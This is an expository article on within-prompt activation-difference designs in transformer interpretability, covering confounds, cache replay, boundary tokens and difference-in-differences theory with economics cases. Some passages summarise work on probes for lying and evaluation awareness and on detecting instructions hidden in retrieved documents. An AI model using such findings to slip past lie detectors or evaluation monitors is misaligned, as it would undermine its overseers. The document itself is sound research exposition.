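# Within-prompt difference designs for isolating behaviour-specific computation in transformers

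## What does a within-prompt difference compare?

A within-prompt difference is a language model's average internal state while it generates a response minus its average internal state while it processes the prompt. The subtraction is meant to isolate the computation behind a behaviour, such as refusing a request, deceiving a user or introspecting. The model's internal state also reflects other properties of the prompt, such as its subject, vocabulary, length and difficulty. The subtraction cancels these if they are equally present in both phases.

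No established method is called a "within-prompt difference design", but the parts of the design are familiar. Most of the available arguments for or against combining them come from experiments on related methods and from the theory of difference-in-differences, which economists use to estimate the effects of policies.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Mainstream models are decoder-only transformers, stacks of several dozen layers. Each token position carries a vector of a few thousand numbers, and each layer adds its output to that vector. The running sum is the residual stream. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, write the update for the token $x_t$ at position $t$ and layer $\ell$ as

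$$h_t^{\ell} = h_t^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}(x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(x_t)$$

The vector $h_t^{\ell}$ is the activation at that layer and position. The attention term brings in information from other positions, and the MLP term (a small neural network inside the layer) transforms the information already at position $t$. Attention at position $t$ draws only on positions 1 to $t$, a restriction called causal masking, so a later token cannot change the activations of an earlier one.

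The model first processes the prompt tokens in the encoding phase, also called prefill. In the generation phase, it produces the response one token at a time, and each new token becomes input for the next. The last prompt token, called the boundary token, is part of the prompt, but its activations produce the first token of the response.

Because of causal masking, the prompt's activations are the same whatever response follows, so all the responses a model might give to one prompt share a single baseline. But response positions can attend to the whole prompt, so the prompt's content can reappear in the response activations, at a strength that isn't known in advance.

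To read one property out of an activation $h$, researchers usually choose a direction, a vector $u$ of length one, and compute the projection $u \cdot h$. This number is large when the activation points along the direction. What it measures depends on where the direction came from.

### An introspection direction and a prompt about CPUs

Dadfar (2026), in *When Models Examine Themselves*, built such a direction for introspection. Dadfar prompted Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct either to examine its own processing and report any "glints" or to describe sunrise over a lake, with light glinting off the water. Dadfar ran ten generations with each prompt and recorded the last-layer activation every time the model wrote the token "glint". The introspection direction is the average activation for the introspective glints minus the average for the lake glints, scaled to length one. Cosine similarity, which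 is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.96 and 0.97 within the two groups but only 0.53 between them.

Dadfar then projected 40 new prompts onto the direction, half of them introspective. The two groups separated almost completely, with means 4.27 standard deviations apart. The only prompt in the overlap was a non-introspective one about CPU architecture. Dadfar attributes its high score to its frequent use of the word "processing".

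That explanation is plausible, since the word also occurs in the prompt that produced the introspective glints and in at least one of the introspective test prompts. Dadfar reports no rerun with the word replaced, so it remains a guess. The CPU prompt is only one stray in forty, but it matters because a detector of the word and a detector of introspection would give different results on it. If introspective prompts tend to mention processing and prompts about freezing water do not, the two detectors would give the same result on nearly all of the other 39.

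### How the prompt can pass for the behaviour

Topic is the most obvious confound. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) subtracts a model's activations on "The cold dog was" from those on "The hot dog was" and translates the result into vocabulary. From layer 8 on, the difference corresponds to food words such as "fried" and "crispy", even though the prompts differ by only one word. Prompts that a model refuses usually differ in topic throughout from prompts that it answers, so the difference between their average activations will reflect topic along with any refusal.

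Wording can do the same when the topic is controlled. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers to tell harmful from harmless prompts by their activations, with over 98% accuracy on familiar data. They then had a model rewrite the harmful prompts with innocent content but the same phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers correctly labelled only 8–37% of these prompts as harmless. When they paraphrased the innocent versions of two of the datasets to change the phrasing too, accuracy recovered to 83–100%.

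Differences in layout can also affect the contrast. Work on "evaluation awareness" tries to detect whether a model distinguishes a test from ordinary use. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a linear probe (a simple classifier on activations) on benchmark questions and chat prompts of matched length. When Devbunova put ordinary chat prompts into benchmark format, the probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluation. With training data in which format and purpose varied independently, the figure fell to 7.2%. The activations therefore contained a signal for purpose, but the usual contrast did not isolate it.

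In research on lying, the confound is often the instruction to lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) point out that in several training sets, the system prompt (the standing instruction placed before the user's message) perfectly predicts which answers are lies. A probe trained on such data may detect the instruction rather than the lie. They tested eight earlier probes on data where truth conflicted with following instructions, with the likelihood of the answer, or with the beliefs of a role the model was playing, and each probe failed at least one of these tests.

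Prompt length alone can predict an outcome. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used activations at the boundary token to predict whether a model would solve each of 444 programming tasks. The score was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing. The number of prompt tokens alone gave 0.657. The activations gave 0.881, which fell to 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from every dimension, so length was a real but minor confound here.

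The effect of difficulty is harder to see, but *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives a clear example with two questions and ten responses to each. On the easy question, nine responses are correct and all ten get a score of one. On the hard question, one response is correct and all ten get a score of zero. The AUC is 0.9 over all twenty responses but 0.5 within either question, because the score doesn't distinguish correct from incorrect responses to the same question. In *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in real probes for correct reasoning. Averaged over four models, the AUC fell from 0.68, 0.66 and 0.72 on three benchmarks to 0.55, 0.51 and 0.52 when they compared only responses to the same question. For one model on one benchmark, the AUC barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.62.

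All of these confounds come from the prompt and are present before the response begins, which is why using each prompt as its own baseline is appealing.

### Three differences

Fix one layer. Let prompt $i$ have $n_i$ prompt tokens and $m_i$ response tokens, and average the activations over each phase:

$$e_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i} h_{i,t} \qquad\qquad g_i = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{t=n_i+1}^{n_i+m_i} h_{i,t}$$

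Here $e$ stands for encoding and $g$ for generation. Let $B$ be a set of prompts that elicit the behaviour and $C$ a set of comparison prompts that do not. A bar means an average over the set.

The **between-prompt difference** compares the two sets in the same phase. In the generation phase it is

$$\bar g_B - \bar g_C$$

and in the encoding phase $\bar e_B - \bar e_C$. This is the field's standard tool. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) gives the usual recipe, in which the difference of means becomes a vector $v$ that researchers add to later activations, $x \leftarrow x + \alpha v$, to push the model towards the behaviour. Dadfar's direction is of this type, with the averages taken at one word. The choice of token positions is up to the researcher. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language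 Models*, a survey of more than 130 papers, accordingly index every activation by position as well as by layer and model component.

The **within-prompt difference** compares the two phases of the same prompt:

$$w_i = g_i - e_i$$

Its average over the behaviour prompts is $\bar w_B$. The **difference-in-differences** subtracts the same quantity for the comparison prompts:

$$\bar w_B - \bar w_C = (\bar g_B - \bar g_C) - (\bar e_B - \bar e_C)$$

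The right-hand side rearranges the same terms. It shows that the difference-in-differences equals the between-prompt difference during the response minus the between-prompt difference that already existed while the model processed the prompts.

Some invented numbers show how far the three can diverge. Suppose these are average projections onto a refusal direction:

| | Prompt tokens | Response tokens | Change |
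|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts the model refuses | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Prompts the model answers | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The between-prompt difference in the generation phase is 4, the within-prompt difference is 5 and the difference-in-differences is 2. The value also rose, by 3, on prompts that the model answers, so someone who looked only at the top row would wrongly attribute the whole increase of 5 to refusal.

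The main weakness of the within-prompt difference is that it has no comparison group. This makes it a before-and-after comparison, not a difference-in-differences, although the subtraction looks similar. It removes what stays constant between prompt and response but keeps everything that changes, including whatever changes every time a model stops processing someone else's text and starts producing its own.

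Adding the comparison group helps only under certain conditions. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) describes the standard case, in which two groups are each measured twice and one receives a treatment between the measurements. The estimate equals the treatment's average effect on the treated group if both groups would have changed equally without the treatment (parallel trends) and the treatment did not affect the first measurement (no anticipation). In a transformer, the two phases would correspond to the two measurements.

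*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) applies difference-in-differences to a language model's performance at successive points in training, to estimate how much the model memorises. The most similar method that uses activations is the "activation delta", which Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Get my drift?* to detect instructions hidden in retrieved documents. They recorded the last token's activation after the model had processed the user's task alone, and again with the document included, then took the difference. A linear classifier on these deltas separated clean documents from tampered ones with an AUC above 0.99. This result is encouraging for subtraction in general, but it is little evidence for subtracting prompt from response, because both activations were recorded before the model generated anything. The classifier also learned from both clean and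 tampered examples, so it had a comparison group, which a within-prompt difference alone lacks.

Other papers subtract a different baseline. *DMDIntel* (2026) subtracts the activation of an empty prompt from every token to remove the effect of the chat template. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) subtracts a clean run's output scores before interpreting an activation transplanted from another prompt.

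### What "behaviour-specific" can mean

Suppose a subtraction leaves a clean direction behind. Calling it specific to the behaviour could still mean three different things.

The weakest meaning is that the component is larger when the behaviour occurs. Dadfar's projection test on 40 prompts is evidence of this kind, and so is any result from the three differences above, because those differences only average readings.

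A stronger meaning is that the component causes the behaviour. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) shows that a direction can distinguish successes from failures even when pushing activations along it does not produce more successes. The paper studies diffusion language models, which revise a partly masked text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. In one of these models, a direction distinguished programs that passed their tests from programs that failed, with an AUC of 0.842. Yet pushing activations towards the "passing" side lowered the share of tasks solved from 0.433 to 0.388, while random pushes of the same size left it at 0.429. Pushing the opposite way cut the share to 0.298, so the direction did affect the model's code, but neither push improved it.

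Although difference-in-differences is a causal method, it does not close this gap, because it estimates the effect of a treatment on an outcome, and here the outcome is the activation. A perfect estimate would show that eliciting the behaviour changes the activation, not that the activation produces the behaviour. Testing the latter requires intervening on the activation, by steering or by activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another run. When Dadfar steered the models by adding the introspection direction, the density of introspective vocabulary rose by 0.59 standard deviations in the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.47 in the 8-billion-parameter one. In the smaller model, however, the direction came from the last layer but was added at the second, so the projection and steering tests may involve different components.

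In the strongest sense, a behaviour-specific component is one that the model uses for nothing else. Dadfar tested this by steering the model while it explained photosynthesis, wrote a recipe and generated code, and found at most two introspective words across the three tasks. But this count would miss any other effect on the recipe or the code. With the CPU prompt, the direction was also strongly active on a text unrelated to introspection, which is evidence against exclusive use.

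## Does a transformer compute differently when it generates than when it reads?

A decoder-only transformer works mechanically the same way when it generates as when it reads. It applies the same weights and causal mask to every token in its context, whether a user typed the token or the model produced it. Activations do differ between prompt and response, sometimes by a lot, but the differences come from the token at each position and the tokens before it. A within-prompt difference therefore compares two parts of one text that the model processes in the same way.

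### One computation on two schedules

In the encoding phase, the model processes all positions of a 50-token prompt in parallel. The last layer at each position outputs a probability for every possible next token, so the model makes 50 predictions. The software ignores the first 49, because the prompt already contains the next token at those positions, and draws the first response token from the fiftieth.

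That token becomes position 51 and passes through the same layers. Attention at position 51 needs the keys and values of the earlier positions, the vectors it uses to find and copy information. The software saved these in a key-value cache during the encoding phase, so the model computes only the new position. Caching doesn't change the result, because causal masking ensures that recomputing the keys and values of positions 1 to 50 would give the same vectors.

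Anyone who has a finished response can therefore feed it back, attached to its prompt, and recover the activations at every position in a single pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses this to check whether a company that sells access to a model ran the model it advertised. The paper notes that reading and generating "perform the same mathematical operations". They differ mainly in speed, since processing many tokens in parallel is often three to five times faster.

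They also point out that such a check cannot show whether the model wrote the text. A dishonest company could write arbitrary text, run the correct model over it and submit the resulting activations, which would match perfectly. So the activations contain no separate record of who wrote a token, although a model may react to text that it would have been unlikely to write.

### How exact is the replay?

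The equivalence holds in exact arithmetic, but computers round, and the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) had three models answer school mathematics problems with and without the cache, using the common 16-bit arithmetic. The two versions eventually produced different text in every case, even when the model always chose the most probable token. No token changed when the models used 32-bit arithmetic.

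This result is compatible with that of Karvonen and colleagues, although it sounds worse. They found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly when they repeated a computation with the same random seed. With a 2% chance of a mismatch at each token, more than nine in ten responses of 128 tokens (the limit that Chodavarapu and Xu used) would differ somewhere. Karvonen and colleagues also kept the original text in place after a mismatch, whereas a model that generates afresh continues from its changed token and may produce a very different response. For measuring activations, feeding back the recorded response is therefore much safer than generating it again.

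Chodavarapu and Xu also tried to undo the divergence by copying the residual stream from the uncached run into the cached one. This removed a median of less than 1% of the divergence, and they conclude that the discrepancy is in the cache. Even so, *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) is evidence that the cache is not a second memory that measurements of the residual stream would miss. It recomputed the keys and values from the residual stream, and they matched the cached ones bit for bit in every full-attention model it tested. The copying probably failed because old rounding errors remained in the keys and values saved at earlier positions.

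Rounding matters more in mixture-of-experts models. These replace the MLP in a layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. *Miles v0.1* (2026) gives the example of a token that goes to experts 2 and 7 during generation but to experts 2 and 8 in the replay, because a tiny numerical difference changed the ranking. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the output scores that two software packages computed from the same weights and text. In a model without experts, the discrepancies were small and consistent with rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, most were equally small but a few were very large, and a major cause was that the two packages chose different experts. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) addresses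 this by recording the router's choices during generation and imposing them on the replay. The same method is worth using when collecting response activations from such a model by replay.

### Are there separate parts for reading and writing?

The same weights could still contain some components that matter mostly for understanding text and others mostly for producing it. Human brains are organised somewhat like this, since an injury can destroy reading and spare writing, or the reverse. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) looked for a similar division in small language models.

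A transformer's input and output matrices do not separate reading from generating. The input matrix turns prompt and response tokens alike into vectors, and the output matrix can turn the final activation at any position into scores for the next token. Some models use one matrix for both jobs, while others learn two. In six models with separate matrices, Saldaña Ulloa measured the similarity between the two on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical) and found values between 0.23 and 0.35.

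Behavioural tests can be scored in a way that makes success at production guarantee success at comprehension. Saldaña Ulloa scored comprehension by whether the model gave the correct form a higher probability than one competitor, and production by whether the model wrote the correct form when it always chose the most probable token. Suppose the correct word is "care" and the competitor is "cares", each a single token. If the model writes "care", then "care" was the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, so it was also more probable than "cares". But the model might give "care" a higher probability than "cares" and still write "and", which would count as comprehension without production. Under this scoring, a model cannot produce a word without comprehending it, so we can't learn anything about how the model works from the absence of such cases.

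Saldaña Ulloa then disabled one attention head or sublayer at a time and measured the damage to both abilities. Among lesions of similar severity the two kinds of damage rose and fell together, with rank correlations of 0.22 to 0.48 in the three models tested. This looked like evidence of shared machinery until Saldaña Ulloa wrote out the scores. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the average log-probabilities of the correct form, the competitor and the model's top choice. Then

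$$\text{comprehension} = a - b \qquad\qquad \text{production} = a - c$$

Both scores contain $a$, so any lesion that lowers $a$ damages both at once. Changes in $a$ alone explained 57% of the variance in comprehension damage and 96% in production damage. When the shared term was removed, the correlation fell to 0.13, barely distinguishable from chance, and Saldaña Ulloa withdrew the claim. The attempt to find components whose lesioning damages one ability more than the other also failed, because the indices mostly tracked how badly a lesion damaged the model overall.

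These experiments do not show whether some components matter more in one phase. They also give a reason for caution about within-prompt differences, which contain a shared term too. Since $w_i = g_i - e_i$, a prompt with an unusually high baseline $e_i$ will tend to show a low difference even if the two phases are unrelated.

### The boundary token belongs to both phases

The phases overlap at one position, the boundary token. Classifying positions by their input token puts it in the prompt, while classifying them by their output token puts it in the response. Under the definition of $e_i$ used so far, it is part of the prompt.

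The choice can matter a great deal. As an invented example, suppose the model will refuse a ten-token prompt. The projection onto a refusal direction is 1 at each of the first nine tokens, 9 at the boundary token, where the refusal begins, and 8 at each of four response tokens.

| Treatment of the boundary token | Prompt average | Response average | Within-prompt difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it with the prompt | 1.8 | 8 | 6.2 |
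| Count it with the response | 1 | 8.2 | 7.2 |
| Leave it out | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Use it as the whole baseline | 9 | 8 | −1 |

Counting the boundary token as part of the prompt lets some of the refusal into the baseline, and how much depends on the prompt's length. With 100 prompt tokens, the first row would give 6.92. If short harmful prompts were compared with long harmless ones, the difference in length would affect the result. Using the boundary token as the whole baseline is far worse, because it subtracts the refusal from itself.

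The last row describes a realistic case, because the final token is often used to summarise a whole prompt. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with brain scans of people who were thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects. At the prompt stage, larger and more creative models resembled the scans more closely, and this relationship weakened after the models had generated responses. The study summarised prompts both by the average over tokens and by the last token alone. The last token's activation already produces the first word of the answer, so it can be used to describe the state just before the answer, but it would make a poor baseline to subtract.

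Di Cicco's programming experiment predicted from this one token whether a model would solve a task, which confirms that the token can hold a lot of information about the coming response. The simplest precaution is to leave it out of both averages. This may not be enough in chat models, where the prompt usually ends with several formatting tokens that close the user's turn and open the model's. All of them come after the request, so any of them could already reflect the decision to refuse. Experiments are needed to find out how much earlier a behaviour can appear.

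### Task information in the prompt and in the answer

Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) compare the phases most directly, in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*. They gave models from three families five yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or a scenario plausible, with 5,000 examples of each. Every prompt had a text to judge, which they call the sample. They put the instruction before or after the sample, or replaced it with four solved examples. At each layer they averaged the activations over the sample tokens and trained a linear probe to predict the correct answer, then did the same with the output tokens.

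Probe accuracy on the sample tokens varied by only ±0.7 percentage points across prompt forms, compared with ±2.2 for the output tokens. Its rank correlation with the models' own accuracy across models, tasks and prompt forms was also weak, at −0.15, compared with 0.62 for the output tokens.

The stability is partly built in. When the instruction comes after the sample, causal masking prevents the sample tokens from reflecting it at all. The informative case is the one where the instruction comes first and the model could use it to interpret the sample. Waldis and colleagues tested this by blocking attention:

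| Attention blocked | Models' accuracy | Probe on sample tokens | Probe on output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the instruction to everything after it | −58 points | −0.8 points | −3.0 points |
| From the instruction to the sample only | −4 points | −0.8 points | not given here |

Cutting the sample off from the instruction did little harm on average, but the effect varied by task. Accuracy fell by 13 points on grammar and rose by 6 on questions about what a character believes. The 58-point drop overstates how much the judgement itself depends on the instruction, because a model that cannot attend to the instruction may also fail to answer "yes" or "no" as required. Waldis and colleagues therefore treat the figure as an upper bound.

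This pattern appears to suit a within-prompt difference, which needs a stable baseline and a response that tracks behaviour, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the answers were single words, which brings back the boundary problem. If the output activation is taken at the word "yes", a probe can partly recover the answer from the word itself, and if it is taken at the position that produced the word, it belongs to the prompt. Second, the output probes agreed most with the models' answers in the early layers, where the current token is easiest to identify. Waldis and colleagues report that this agreement reached only about 60%, though, so the word cannot be the whole explanation.

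The other reason is that they trained separate probes for the two phases. Two probes can be equally accurate while relying on different directions, but subtraction cancels a signal only if it points the same way in both phases. Stable accuracy on the sample tokens therefore doesn't show that subtracting them would remove anything from the response.

### The response can represent the prompt better than the prompt does

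Subtraction also requires the prompt's content to be about equally strong in both phases. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, found a large difference. They gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions from Wikipedia and asked it to imagine each scene, without showing it the images. They averaged its last-layer activations separately over the prompt tokens and over 128 response tokens, and used each set of averages to compute how similar every caption was to every other. Their score measures how well these similarities match the ones a separate vision model finds between the images, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

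The response tokens scored 0.410 and the prompt tokens 0.184, even though the prompt contained the caption. The mean over all response tokens beat any individual response token, but the mean over prompt tokens did no better than the best late ones. Causal masking may explain this, because an early prompt token cannot reflect the words after it, so including it dilutes the average. Shuffling the pairs of captions and images removed the benefit of averaging, so the benefit does not come only from smoothing out noise.

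Part of the gap may come from the choice of layer. The headline comparison used the last layer, but prompt activations matched the images best in the middle of the network, while response activations matched them well in the late layers. This is a problem for within-prompt differences, which have to use the same layer for both phases.

One result suggests that the advantage of the response is not due to generation as such, since a model can evidently benefit from a helpful description it didn't write. Wang, Isola and Cheung fed text written by Qwen3 to a weaker model, OLMo3, and OLMo3's activations matched the images better than when it processed its own text. Qwen3's text was probably more accurate, as one of OLMo3's own responses placed an Irish power station in Canada. Authorship still mattered, though. When Qwen3 generated text, its score rose and fell in a regular sequence as it introduced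 the task, repeated the prompt, recalled facts and described the scene, and this sequence vanished when OLMo3 processed the same text. This is compatible with the equivalence of reading and generation, which holds only for the same model and the same context.

If the prompt's content is stronger in the response, subtracting $e_i$ removes only part of it, and we can mistake the remainder for behaviour. The agreement score compares patterns of similarity, not the size of a projection, so we can't use it to determine how much would remain.

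### Do the phases use the same experts?

Mixture-of-experts models offer another way to compare the phases, because the router's choices show which parts of the network each token used. In *KEEP*, Kleinegger and Alistarh (2026) wanted to run large models on small computers by loading only the experts a given response needs. They ranked experts by the average size of their contribution to the layer's output, separately for the prompt and the response, and measured the overlap for 24 prompts in mathematics, coding, science, creative writing and general knowledge.

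| Experts compared | Overlap expected by chance | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 25% | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Top half | 50% | 69% | 72% | 72% |

In most of these cases, the overlap is a little less than halfway between chance and complete agreement. Some of this overlap may not be specific to the prompt, because an expert that is important for nearly all text would appear in both lists.

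In *ELDR*, Choi, Cho and colleagues (2026) counted how often each expert was active during the prompt and during the response, for 1,000 requests in each of six combinations of model and workload. The two sets of counts from the same request had an average correlation of 0.69 (0.56 to 0.79 across the six combinations). As a control, they paired the prompt of one request with the response to another, and the correlation fell to 0.18. Most of the agreement is therefore specific to the request. Much of it probably reflects topic and language, because code, law and medicine activated different experts, as did English and Chinese.

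This supports using subtraction to remove topic as a confound, because much of the topic signal is evidently present in both phases. But a correlation of 0.69 leaves about half of the variance unexplained. Some of that could be noise from short texts. Comparing two halves of the same response would show how much expert use varies within a single phase.

Noise can't explain all of the change, because Kleinegger and Alistarh predicted much of it. They replayed 3,584 calibration prompts with the model's own responses to record the experts, then fitted a linear map for each layer from expert use in the prompt to expert importance in the response. Experts chosen with this map captured nearly as much of the response's total expert contribution as the best choice in hindsight. Keeping the prompt's most important experts did much worse. Expert use is only indirect evidence about the residual stream,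 but if the same holds there, the prompt predicts the response well through a fitted map and is a poor substitute for it when used unchanged, as it is when $e_i$ is subtracted directly.

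## What does difference-in-differences identify?

Difference-in-differences uses the comparison group's change to estimate how the treated group would have changed without treatment. The assumptions behind this are easier to see in studies of minimum wages and training programmes than when the units are prompts and the outcome is activations.

### The outcome nobody observes

In the standard case of two groups and two periods, let $D_i = 1$ if unit $i$ belongs to the treated group and $D_i = 0$ if it belongs to the comparison group. Each unit has two potential outcomes in each period $t$. $Y_{it}(1)$ is its outcome if it receives the treatment between the periods, and $Y_{it}(0)$ is its outcome if it never does. We can observe only one of the two for any unit. The target is the average treatment effect on the treated, or ATT:

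$$\mathrm{ATT} = E[\,Y_{i2}(1) - Y_{i2}(0) \mid D_i = 1\,]$$

Here $E$ is the average over the population. The data contain $Y_{i2}(1)$ for treated units but not $Y_{i2}(0)$, the outcome they would have had without treatment.

Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, a review of the theory, fill this gap with no anticipation and parallel trends. In this notation, no anticipation is $Y_{i1}(1) = Y_{i1}(0)$ for every treated unit, and parallel trends is

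$$E[\,Y_{i2}(0) - Y_{i1}(0) \mid D_i = 1\,] = E[\,Y_{i2}(0) - Y_{i1}(0) \mid D_i = 0\,]$$

The derivation starts from the change we can observe in the treated group:

$$
\begin{aligned}
E[Y_{i2} - Y_{i1} \mid D_i = 1] &= E[Y_{i2}(1) - Y_{i1}(1) \mid D_i = 1] \\
&= E[Y_{i2}(1) - Y_{i1}(0) \mid D_i = 1] && \text{(no anticipation)} \\
&= \mathrm{ATT} + E[Y_{i2}(0) - Y_{i1}(0) \mid D_i = 1] && \text{(definition of the ATT)} \\
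&= \mathrm{ATT} + E[Y_{i2}(0) - Y_{i1}(0) \mid D_i = 0] && \text{(parallel trends)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The derivation uses parallel trends only in the last line, to replace the change the treated group would have had without treatment, which is unobservable, with the comparison group's observed change. Subtracting this observed change from both sides leaves the ATT.

The same algebra shows how a wrong assumption biases the estimate. If the treated group would have changed by $\delta$ more than the comparison group without treatment, the estimate is $\mathrm{ATT} + \delta$, however large the sample. If the treatment had already shifted the first measurement by $a$, the estimate is $\mathrm{ATT} - a$. The groups can start at different levels, though, because parallel trends restricts only how they change.

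Writing unit $i$'s outcome as a function of its own treatment alone also implicitly assumes no interference, meaning that treating one unit doesn't affect another. If it does, the comparison group no longer shows what happens without the treatment.

### The New Jersey minimum wage

In April 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania left its own unchanged. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states by telephone, once before the increase and again about eight months later. In *Minimum Wages and Employment* (1994), they reported average employment per restaurant, counted in full-time equivalents:

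| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.44 | 21.03 | +0.59 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.33 | 21.17 | −2.16 |

The difference-in-differences is 0.59 − (−2.16) = 2.75 jobs per restaurant. A simple model of the labour market predicts that a higher minimum wage reduces employment, but Card and Krueger found no indication that it did. They also compared New Jersey restaurants that had already paid more than $5.00 an hour with those in the state that had paid less, since the law affected the higher-wage group much less.

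Most of the 2.75 comes from job losses in Pennsylvania. New Jersey's restaurants added about half a job each, so the estimate measures the law's effect only if they would have lost about two each without the law, as Pennsylvania's did. If something local caused Pennsylvania's decline, New Jersey's restaurants might have lost nothing without the law, and the effect would be closer to half a job per restaurant.

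The other two assumptions could also fail. Suppose New Jersey's restaurants expected the increase and each cut one job before the first survey. The baseline would be one job too low and the estimate one job too high. Or suppose higher prices in New Jersey sent customers across the border. Pennsylvania's restaurants would have hired more staff because of New Jersey's law, and the estimate would be too low.

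Critics mainly attacked the data. Richard Berman argued from the payroll records of 71 restaurants that the increase had reduced employment in New Jersey, and that payroll records were inherently more accurate than a telephone survey (recounted in Economic Policy Institute, 1996). David Neumark and William Wascher then assembled payroll records from 230 restaurants for *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*. The standard deviation of employment changes was three times as large in the telephone data as in the payroll records. Random errors of this kind make an estimate less precise without biasing it, but errors that differ between the states would bias it.

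*A Reanalysis of the Effect of the New Jersey Minimum Wage Increase* (Card and Krueger, 1998) reports a problem of that second kind in the payroll records. It traces the disagreement to a few restaurants belonging to one franchisee, who had supplied the original Pennsylvania payroll data. Trends also differed sharply between firms that reported weekly, every two weeks or monthly. After Card and Krueger controlled for the reporting interval, hours grew equally in the two states. This supports the conclusion that the law did not reduce employment, but not that it added as many as 2.75 jobs per restaurant.

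### When people enrol because of a bad year

Parallel trends can fail because of how units are selected into treatment. Training programmes are the classic example because they recruit people who have recently struggled to find work. *Using the Longitudinal Structure of Earnings to Estimate the Effect of Training* (Ashenfelter and Card, 1984) studied men who entered a US federal programme in 1976. Between 1970 and 1975, the trainees' real earnings fell by $200, while those of a comparison group rose by about $1,700. In most such programmes, participants' earnings dip before they enrol, a pattern known as Ashenfelter's dip.

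If part of the dip is temporary, trainees' earnings will rise again without any training. A worker might normally earn $10,000, earn $7,000 in a bad year, enrol, and be back at $10,000 two years later. If the comparison group's earnings stayed flat, the difference-in-differences estimate of the programme's effect would be $3,000 even if the programme taught nothing.

One remedy is to use a base year as far before the bad year as the final measurement is after it, so that the temporary loss affects both measurements equally. Ashenfelter and Card tried this with earnings in 1978 as the outcome. If men enrolled because of their earnings in 1976, the right base year was 1974, and the estimated effect was about zero. If they enrolled because of their earnings in 1975, the right base year was 1972, and the programme appeared to lower their earnings by about $700 a year. Ashenfelter and Card could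 not tell from the data which year had mattered, and they called the simple estimates unconvincing. *The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation* (Heckman and Smith, 1999) also concludes that conventional difference-in-differences misses important differences between participants and everyone else.

How much selection can the method tolerate? Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, give an exact answer. Suppose we know what information determines who gets treated, but not how. Parallel trends then holds for every possible selection rule only if that information does not help to predict whose untreated outcome will change by more or less than average. What this requires depends on the information:

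- If selection uses only fixed traits, such as a person's long-run earning power, those traits must not predict the change.
- If it also uses the outcome in the first period, any gap that exists then must be expected to persist in full.
- If it can use anything, including future shocks, every unit's untreated outcome must change by exactly the same amount, which is rarely plausible.

Ghanem and colleagues also derive the size of the error when gaps persist only in part. Let $G$ be the average outcome of the treated group minus that of the comparison group in the first period, and let $\rho$ be the fraction of such a gap that would persist to the second period without treatment. Then

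$$\text{bias} = (\rho - 1)\,G + S$$

where $S$ is the average difference between the groups in later shocks that nobody could have predicted from earlier information. If $\rho = 1$, the starting gap does no harm. If $\rho < 1$, the gap would have narrowed by itself, and the estimate counts the narrowing as an effect of the treatment.

They applied the formula to another American training programme, for which a randomised experiment gives a trustworthy estimate of the effect, $1,794 a year. When they compared the experiment's 185 trainees with 15,992 people from outside it, difference-in-differences gave $3,621, which is $1,827 more than the experimental estimate, even though the two groups' trends from 1974 to 1975 were not detectably different.

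The starting gap explains how the error could be so large. The trainees earned $12,119 less than the comparison group in 1975, and within the comparison group about 0.695 of an earnings gap persisted to 1978. So the first term is (0.695 − 1) × (−12,119), or about $3,700. The second term may have offset part of this. Relative to the comparison group, the trainees earned $2,049 less in 1975 than their 1974 earnings predicted. If the same shortfall applied in 1978, the total bias would be about $1,650, close to the true excess. With a persistence of 0.603 instead, estimated from the earlier years, it would be about $2,760. The formula gets the direction of the bias right, but the size it gives depends on guesses about $\rho$ and $S$.

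### Events that affect only one group

Even without selection on past or future outcomes, something else may happen to one group between the measurements. Roth and colleagues show why this matters with a simple model of the untreated outcome:

$$Y_{it}(0) = \alpha_i + \phi_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

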